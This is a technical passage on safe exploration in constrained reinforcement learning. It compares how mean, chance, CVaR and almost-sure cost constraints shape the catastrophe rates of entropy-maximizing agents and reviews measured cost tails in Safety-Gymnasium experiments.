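A small example illustrates these shapes numerically. In each episode, the agent visits one of 100 places. Ninety cost nothing, nine cost 10 each, and one is a catastrophe that costs 1,000. For each constraint, the table compares the highest probability of catastrophe it permits with the probability that maximizes entropy.

| Constraint | Highest permitted probability | Probability at maximum entropy | Chance of at least one catastrophe in 10,000 episodes | Entropy in nats |
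| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 1% | Over 99.99% | 4.605 |
| Mean cost of at most 1 | 0.1% | 0.0127% | 72% | 4.596 |
| Any cost in at most 5% of episodes | 5% | 0.5% | Over 99.99% | 4.588 |
| CVaR at 5% of at most 20 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 99.4% | 4.597 |
| CVaR at 5% of at most 1 | 0.005% | About 10^−132 | About 10^−128 | 4.520 |
| No cost in any episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.500 |

Under the budget on the mean, λ is about 0.00438. A free place has a weight of 1, a place that costs 10 has a weight of 0.957, and the catastrophe has a weight of 0.0125. The weights of all the places add up to 98.63, so the catastrophe has a probability of 0.0127 percent. The nine mild places contribute 0.873 to the mean cost and the catastrophe contributes 0.127, which add up to the budget of 1.

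Under the chance constraint, the agent puts 0.5 percent probability on each of the ten costly places. The mean cost is then 5.45, and 92 percent of it comes from the catastrophe.

With a CVaR limit of 20, the best threshold is 10. The agent can visit the mild places as often as the free ones, and the catastrophe's probability p must satisfy 990p ≤ 0.05 × (20 − 10), so p can be at most about 0.05 percent. With a limit of 1, the best threshold is zero, and the mean cost can be at most 0.05. That allowance is so small that the agent uses nearly all of it on the mild places.

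Small probabilities add up over many episodes. If the probability of a catastrophe in one episode is p, the chance of at least one in n episodes is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the expected number is np. Over 10,000 episodes, the expected number of catastrophes is 100 without a constraint, 50 under the chance constraint, five under the looser CVaR limit and 1.3 under the budget on the mean.

The agent gains little entropy from these visits to the catastrophic place. If the designer bans that place and keeps the budget on the mean, the agent can visit the other 99 places evenly at a mean cost of 0.91, and its entropy falls by only 0.0006 nats. The same ban reduces entropy by 0.002 nats under the looser CVaR limit and by 0.005 nats under the chance constraint. Banning all ten costly places reduces the unconstrained entropy by 0.105 nats. A designer who can identify the worst place should therefore ban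 it and leave the milder hazards to a softer constraint.

### How the ranking changes

In the table, the budget on the mean allows fewer catastrophes than the chance constraint or the looser CVaR limit. That order depends on the numbers. Changing only the cost of the catastrophe gives these probabilities:

| Cost of the catastrophe | Mean cost of at most 1 | Any cost in at most 5% of episodes | CVaR at 5% of at most 20 |
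| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.21% | 0.5% | 0.56% |
| 1,000 | 0.0127% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.00097% | 0.5% | 0.005% |

When a catastrophe has a cost of 100, the chance constraint allows fewer catastrophes than the CVaR limit, but at a cost of 10,000 it leads to 100 times as many as the CVaR limit does.

The result is even more sensitive to the size of the budget on the mean. With the catastrophe back at 1,000:

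| Budget on the mean | Probability of catastrophe | Entropy in nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.51% | 4.604 |
| 1 | 0.0127% | 4.596 |
| 0.8 | 9 in a billion | 4.594 |
| 0.5 | About 10^−30 | 4.583 |

At a budget of 6, the agent causes slightly more catastrophes than under the chance constraint. Cutting the budget from 1 to 0.8 makes catastrophes more than 10,000 times rarer and hardly affects coverage. This is because visiting the mild places as often as the free ones takes a budget of 0.91. Below that level, the agent has to ration its visits, and catastrophes use by far the most budget for the entropy they add.

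This protection is fragile because it comes from the agent's preferences, not from the constraint. A budget of 0.8 still permits a catastrophe in 0.08 percent of episodes. If the other 99 places had zero cost, visiting them would use none of the budget, and the optimal agent would have a catastrophe in the full 0.08 percent of episodes.

Tightening the chance constraint is a poor substitute. To reduce catastrophes to 0.0127 percent of episodes, the designer would have to limit all costly visits to 0.127 percent of episodes, and the entropy would fall to 4.507. Redefining the bad event works much better. A constraint that limits only episodes costing more than 10 can hold catastrophes to the same 0.0127 percent at an entropy of 4.596. But if only the catastrophic place counts as unsafe and the limit stays at 5 percent, the constraint has no effect, because an unconstrained agent goes there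 in only 1 percent of episodes.

The CVaR limit is also an exception to the rule that the optimum visits everything. At a limit of exactly 10, the agent can visit the mild places freely, since no tail average can exceed 10 if no episode does. Those visits make up 9 percent of episodes, so every episode in the worst 5 percent already has a cost of 10, and even one catastrophe in a billion episodes would break the limit. Giving up enough mild visits to make room for the catastrophe would lose more entropy than it gained, so the optimal probability of catastrophe is exactly zero. At a limit of 9.9 it is about 5 × 10^−31, and at 10.1 it is 0.0005 percent. The general theorem doesn't apply here because the set of policies that satisfy a CVaR limit need not be convex.

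### How far a trained agent follows the optimum

The result also depends on exact entropy, which many algorithms avoid. Hazan and colleagues note that entropy isn't smooth in the technical sense that their proof requires, and they replace it with a smoothed version. *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (2019) does the same because the unbounded slope hinders online optimization. Wolf and colleagues analyze the version

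−Σ p log(p + σ),

whose slope at zero is log(1/σ). For 100 outcomes and a tolerance of 0.1, their formula sets σ at 0.00025, which gives a slope of 8.3. Under the CVaR limit of 1, the price of a catastrophe is 299 nats, so the smoothed optimum is exactly zero instead of 10^−132. But under a mean budget of 1 the smoothed optimum still includes the catastrophe. Visiting the other 99 places evenly leaves 0.09 of the budget unspent, and the agent gains entropy by spending it.

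A different entropy could produce zero probabilities at more realistic budgets. Li, Yang and Zhang show that Tsallis entropy, a family of alternatives to Shannon entropy, can have a finite slope at zero and lead to policies that never take the worst actions. Its simplest form is 1 − Σ p². With the 100 places and a mean budget of 0.9, an agent that maximizes this never visits the catastrophic place, and its Shannon entropy is still 4.595. An agent that maximizes Shannon entropy under the same budget goes there in 0.0036 percent of episodes. At a budget of 1, however, the Tsallis agent goes there too, in 0.0099 percent of episodes, so a finite slope produces zero probabilities only if the budget is tight enough.

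Another premise is that the budget has slack, meaning that some policy costs less than the budget. Without slack, the agent can't offset a visit to a costly state by lowering its cost elsewhere, so it can reach only states that some minimum-cost policy visits. The usual example is a budget of zero. The guarantee of Wolf and colleagues relies on a finite multiplier, so it doesn't cover this case with exact entropy if the agent can reach a costly state.

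The infinite incentive also depends on the objective averaging visits over all possible episodes. Rewarding coverage within each episode would remove it. *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* measures coverage by the visits the agent actually makes in one run. In a run of 1,000 steps, a single visit to a new state adds at most about 0.008 nats, and the entropy of the whole run can't exceed log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the designer subtracts more than that for entering a dangerous state, no gain in coverage within that run can make up for it.

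Sampling also weakens the incentive. At the optimum under a mean budget of 1, only about one in 400 batches of 20 episodes contains a catastrophe. In such a batch, the estimated occupancy of the catastrophic place is at least 5 percent, so its entropy reward is at most 3.0, which is less than the catastrophe's penalty of 4.4. The agent therefore learns to avoid the place, although its true occupancy would earn 9.0 and the exact objective would favor an occasional visit. From the other batches, the agent learns nothing about the place. Estimators based on distances between visited states, like the one in CEM, also give no information about a state that is missing from the batch. The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues requires an estimate accurate to within a fixed error for every state, and such an estimate can't distinguish a very rarely visited state from one that is never visited.

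This blindness doesn't make the agent safe, because most policy networks use a softmax function, which gives every available action a positive probability. A trained agent may therefore visit any reachable state, whatever its objective, unless a mask removes the dangerous actions. By contrast, an agent that can't randomize can't take a risk in only one episode out of 8,000 if its environment is also deterministic. Moldovan and Abbeel found that the solutions to their constrained problem were usually random and sometimes led to aimless wandering, so they removed the randomness in favor of safety.

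Finally, the entropy gains are smaller than the precision of most training. With a mean budget of 1, an agent can be within 0.011 nats of the maximum entropy whether it never visits the catastrophic place or visits it in 0.05 percent of episodes, four times the optimal rate. Tian proves that a distribution must approach the optimum if its entropy and averages approach their optimal values, but the bound is loose on this scale. With an entropy gap of 0.001 nats and the same mean cost, the bound still allows the probabilities to differ by a total of 0.045.

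Experiments can more easily show whether the agent uses up its budget. In the cart-and-pole task of Wolf and colleagues, the agent had to swing the pole up to reach new states, which pushed its cost toward the limit. Later policies moved even closer to swing the pole up faster, but they didn't always use the whole budget. With the largest penalty weight, the final constraint value averaged 13.7 below the limit, with a standard deviation of 8.1.

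## Measured cost tails

The mathematics of each constraint shows how bad the cost tail may get, but the actual tail depends on the policies that training produces. Tetteh and Fleming measured it for agents with a task.

The experiments used Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 1,000 steps per episode and a cost budget of 25. After training, each policy ran for 100 episodes, and the average of the ten highest episode costs gave an estimate of CVaR at the 10 percent level. A policy counted as tail-safe if this average was at most 25. The agent always took its policy's mean action instead of sampling one, so any variation between episodes came from the environment, which in the navigation tasks draws a new layout at each reset.

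### Tails under a limit on the mean

The first experiment compared five algorithms that limit mean cost. Three use a multiplier, while CPO and FOCOPS build the limit into each policy update. In PointGoal1, a robot drives to a goal among hazards. PointGoal2 is a harder version, and in PointButton1 the robot has to press the right button while avoiding fixed and moving obstacles. Each row averages one to four training runs, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

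| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Average cost of worst 10% | Share of all cost in worst 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
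| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 29% |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 45% |

The tail averages are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine rows the mean is over budget too, so the mean alone is enough to show that those policies failed. Only CPO on PointGoal1 has a mean within budget and a tail average over it. Its mean cost is 19, and about 73 percent of its total cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes. If all of it had, the tail average would have reached its maximum of 190.

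Cost was most concentrated in the policies with the lowest returns. The three policies with returns above 25 incurred about a quarter of their cost in the worst tenth of episodes, while SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal2, with a return of zero, incurred 89 percent of its cost there. A later experiment on PointPush1, another navigation task, fits this pattern. SAC-Lagrangian had a return of about zero, a mean cost of 8 and a tail average of 76, so nearly all of its cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

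One possible reason is that a heavily penalized agent learns to do very little. This keeps it safe in most layouts, but if it gets stuck in a hazard, it incurs a cost at every step until the episode ends. Tetteh and Fleming did find that cost accumulated over long stretches in the worst navigation episodes, but they didn't test this explanation.

### Four stricter constraints

Next, they asked whether a stricter constraint could bring the tail within budget without destroying the agent's return. They tried four families of methods in 38 training runs, with a single run for each configuration:

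| Family | What changes | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feasibility gating | A critic predicts whether a violation lies ahead, and the agent gives priority to avoiding it | 13 |
| Budget as state | The agent sees its remaining budget and receives a penalty instead of reward once it has overspent | 4 |
| Tail-driven multiplier | The multiplier responds to the tail of the last ten episodes instead of the mean | 12 |
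| Quantile-CVaR critic | The agent pays for the predicted tail cost of each action | 9 |

Standardized measurements are available for 17 policies on PointGoal1, including an unconstrained reference policy. None was tail-safe. As the penalties grew, the return fell toward zero, but the tail average cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. Among the methods with a multiplier, only runs with a multiplier near zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far over budget. On PointButton1, the return was near zero at every setting, and the tail average cost stayed between 200 and 420.

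These results are evidence about training, not about what the constraints permit. A policy with a tail average of 130 breaks both a CVaR limit of 25 and an almost-sure budget of 25. If the robot starts clear of any hazard and nothing else moves, standing still satisfies all these limits. Many of the trained agents earned hardly more reward than a stationary robot would and incurred far more cost. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may occupy places the robot must cross to do its task, but say that their results don't isolate the cause.

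The tail-driven multiplier was also based on very little data. The worst tenth of ten episodes is one episode, so a single unlucky layout could raise the penalty sharply.

### Why locomotion was easier

In the speed-limited locomotion tasks, several methods controlled the cost tail. Tetteh and Fleming adapted ORAC, the optimistic CVaR method of McCarthy and colleagues, into OQ-SAC. It was tail-safe in every run on three of four locomotion tasks. On the fourth, it was tail-safe in four of five runs, and the other run had a tail average of 28.3. On four navigation tasks, neither OQ-SAC nor the two Lagrangian methods they compared it with were tail-safe, and no average return exceeded 7.

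Special treatment of the tail turned out to be unnecessary for this success:

| Method | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah worst 10% | Hopper return | Hopper worst 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC-Lagrangian, budget 25 | 3,255 | 597 | 1,164 | 97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, lower budget in training (one run) | 1,693 | Within 25 | 1,000 | Within 25 |
| OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| OQ-SAC with mean cost in place of CVaR | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
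| Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic | 2,756 | 0 | 1,016 | 179.8 |

A method based on the mean can work here because CVaR at 10 percent is at most ten times the mean, so any policy with a mean cost of 2.5 or less keeps its CVaR within the limit of 25. OQ-SAC's mean costs on the four locomotion tasks were 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 2.4. A robot can run just below a speed limit and still earn most of its reward, so the agent loses little reward by reducing its mean cost almost to zero. OQ-SAC also keeps its multiplier fixed, so it penalizes cost at the same rate even after the mean falls below 25.

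Tetteh and Fleming argue that the tail is controllable when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. They ran one OQ-SAC policy per task for 200 episodes. On HalfCheetah every episode was within budget, and on Walker2d 99.5 percent were, with median returns of about 2,900 in both. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, only 7 percent of episodes were both safe and high in return.

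Part of this explanation is true by definition. If ten or more episodes out of 100 have costs above 25, the ten worst must average more than 25, so a tail-safe policy needs at least 91 safe episodes. The more useful part is about whether the task allows a policy to earn a high return safely in nearly every layout.

To probe this, they varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 and kept OQ-SAC's settings fixed:

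| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Average cost of worst 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

As the number of hazards rises from one to four to eight, the return hardly changes while the cost tail gets much worse, as expected if more hazards leave fewer safe routes. But each row is a single training run, the second row breaks the pattern, and no setting was tail-safe. Every run also used the same multiplier, so the test can't show whether a higher one would have controlled the tail with only one hazard.

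The first two rows also show how a chance constraint can mislead. With one hazard, ten episodes exceeded the budget, at an average cost of 40.9. With two hazards, only six did, but their average cost must have been at least 177. A constraint that lets at most 8 percent of episodes exceed the budget would accept the two-hazard policy and reject the one-hazard policy.

Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that their comparison confounds the type of task with the type of cost. At least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task, where the cost came from a speed limit, but none did on any navigation task, where the cost came from obstacles.

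Locomotion and navigation tasks also differ in randomness. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) describes Safety-Gymnasium's locomotion tasks as otherwise deterministic and adds noise to the agent's actions to create risk. A policy that is safe once in such a task may well be safe nearly every time, whereas a navigating robot faces a new layout in each episode. This can't be the full explanation, because one SAC-Lagrangian policy on the HalfCheetah locomotion task had costs in two separate clusters, with 85 of 200 episodes above 250.

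The estimates are rough because most come from three training runs and each tail average uses ten episodes. An evaluation of 100 episodes also has a 78 percent chance of missing a disaster that happens in one episode out of 400.

### Evidence from other evaluations

Navigation tails may be easier to control than these results suggest. In the tests by McCarthy and colleagues, PointGoal1 episodes lasted 400 steps, so the limit of 10 gave the same allowance per step. When trained to limit the average cost of its worst quarter of episodes, ORAC met the limit and earned a reward of 32.8, compared with 35.1 for an agent with a limit on mean cost. Even if all the cost in that quarter fell in the worst tenth of episodes, that tenth would average at most 25, or 2.5 times the limit. The best PointGoal1 result among Tetteh and Fleming's five standard algorithms was 4.4 times their limit.

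The two studies used different training setups as well as different algorithms. McCarthy and colleagues trained for five million steps, or about 12,500 of their short episodes, and used longer simulation timesteps to speed up training. A standard run in the other study lasted about 1,000 full-length episodes. Safety reduced reward more on PointButton1, where ORAC earned 11.2 instead of 14.6 and still exceeded its limit.

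In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) trained policies with seven methods on five tasks, with five runs per method on each task. Of the 175 final policies, 18 met the cost budget on average but exceeded it in the tail, defined as the worst 5 percent of episodes. Each policy was evaluated for only 20 episodes, so its tail was a single episode. They also designed the cost to spike occasionally, so the count shows that the problem occurs in trained agents, but not how common it is in ordinary tasks.

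Their results help a little to separate the effects of task and cost, because they used the same cost formula in both domains, although its coefficients varied between tasks. For the three methods that limit mean cost in the standard way, the worst episode's cost was 1.4 to 3.1 times the mean in navigation and 1.1 to 1.3 times the mean in locomotion. So the relative tails were larger in navigation even without the contrast between obstacles and speed limits.

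*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines the cost tail during training. Its algorithm compares recent episode costs with a reference distribution of acceptable costs, and stops pursuing reward when the two differ too much. The paper reports fewer and milder violations during training than with competing methods. The check treats every cost above the budget as equal to the budget, so it responds to how many episodes exceed the budget but not to how far they exceed it.

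### Long runs of unsafe steps

Even a full distribution of episode costs leaves out when the cost occurred. Eckel and colleagues proposed a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC, to distinguish one long violation from many short ones:

1. For each training episode, divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode.
2. Keep the highest value in each batch of episodes.
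3. Split training into thirds and average the highest 10 percent of these values in each third.

One test used a simple task in which an agent moves around a forbidden circle. At the hardest level, CPO and Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic were each unsafe in 11 percent of all training steps. In the last third of training, their EMCC values were 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic. In its worst episodes, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic therefore spent about half the time in one unbroken violation, a difference from CPO that can't be seen in the total count of unsafe steps.

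Some of the other comparisons are less reliable because the batches differ in size. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, while the other methods collected one. The highest of 10 or 20 values tends to be larger than a single value, so the measure makes CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian look worse than they are. CPO had the lower value despite this bias, which strengthens its result.

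A low EMCC doesn't make a policy safe either. On three levels of the circle task, TRPO-Lagrangian ended training with the lowest or joint-lowest EMCC, but it had settled on a short path straight through the forbidden area. Its final cost was about 9, above the limit of 5.

At the one-way door, all the unsafe steps in an episode are consecutive, so EMCC gives no information beyond the episode cost. It is more useful for hazards that an agent can leave, because it distinguishes a robot that is stuck from one that keeps brushing against obstacles. A run of unsafe steps that lasts until the end of the episode suggests that the agent couldn't get out, but the agent might also have chosen to stay.

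Measured cost can also understate an accident that ends the episode. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* assigns a cost of 1 to each step too close to an obstacle and the same cost to a collision, which ends the run and prevents any further cost. Among the constrained methods, one that limits the mean had the lowest average cost, 1.17, and collided in 4.0 percent of episodes. The paper's own CVaR method had an average cost of 1.52 and collided in 1.7 percent. The difference in collision rates is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it doesn't establish which method is safer, but average cost is a poor measure of collisions when costs are assigned this way.

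The type of constraint alone didn't determine the collision rate. The two methods that limit mean cost had collision rates of 4 and 36 percent, and the three CVaR methods had rates of 1.7, 12 and 24 percent. On a physical robot, the best method's rate rose to 8 percent over 500 trials.

### What carries over to coverage-seeking agents

All these measurements come from agents that pursued a task reward. For coverage-seeking agents, both Yang and Spaan and Wolf et al. report safety only as average cost. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) adds rewards for novel observations to help safety-constrained teams explore. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published the distribution of episode costs for an agent trained only to maximize state entropy.

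The bounds that the mean cost places on the tail also apply to a coverage-seeking agent, because they don't depend on the objective. But the agent may have to give up a different amount of its objective to get the mean low enough for a safe tail.

Safe, high-coverage episodes are probably more common than safe, high-return ones, because an agent that seeks coverage has no particular place to reach and can explore elsewhere if one route is dangerous. A robot whose goal lies behind a row of hazards must take a risk or fail. Avoiding hazards altogether also reduces coverage only slightly when they fill a small part of the environment, as in the example of 100 places.

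Coverage exposes the agent to more danger. A robot with a task can learn one safe route and repeat it, while a coverage-seeking robot has to go near every hazard to visit the safe ground around it. If each close pass carries a 1 percent risk of an accident, a robot that makes five passes has an accident in about 5 percent of episodes, and one that makes 50 has an accident in about 39 percent. The entropy objective also rewards the agent for entering the hazards themselves, whereas a task reward usually gives it a reason to enter one only as a shortcut.

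Which effect is stronger may depend on whether the entropy covers only the robot's position or also its sensor readings. If hazards move at every reset and the entropy covers only position, the agent can visit every position over many episodes without ever entering a hazard. If the entropy also covers sensor readings, being inside a hazard is a distinct state, so the agent has a reason to go there. An experiment with a fixed layout would avoid this ambiguity.

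The evaluation would also need changes. Taking the mean action is reasonable for a robot with a task, but a coverage-seeking agent relies on random choices. If it goes through a one-way door by chance in one episode out of 40, its mean action could take it through every time or never. State entropy also has no direct equivalent of the return of a safe episode. An experimenter could pool the visits from all episodes within budget and calculate their entropy. If this is close to the entropy of all episodes, the agent doesn't depend on its unsafe episodes for coverage.

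### A test of the constraints

A direct test would train agents with the same entropy objective and change only the constraint. A suitable environment would have a fixed layout with a mild hazard, a severe hazard and a one-way door, and be small enough that a planner could calculate the exact optimum for comparison. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Train one group of agents with no constraint and one for each family: a mean budget, a chance limit on entering the far side, a CVaR limit, an almost-sure budget and a ban on the far side. Show every agent the time and its remaining budget, so that none has an advantage in information.
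2. Try several limits for each constraint and compare agents with similar state entropy. A budget of 25 on the mean and one of 25 on every episode are not equally strict.
3. Run each final policy for at least 3,000 episodes, sampling its actions as in training. If no agent goes through the door in 3,000 episodes, the true rate is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence.
4. Publish the cost of every episode, along with the longest run of unsafe steps and the state entropy.
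5. Record irreversible entries separately from cost, including when in the episode they occur.

The final step matters because an agent's behavior can be acceptable on cost but not on irreversibility, or the reverse. An agent that goes through the one-way door in every episode with 25 steps left would pass Tetteh and Fleming's criterion.

An experimenter could also use the same environment to study the question about safe episodes, by training a second set of agents to reach a goal under the same constraints and comparing how much return and coverage each set loses as the limits tighten. Counting irreversible entries throughout training would show how many resets each method needed before it learned to avoid the door, which matters because a physical robot may not get even one reset.
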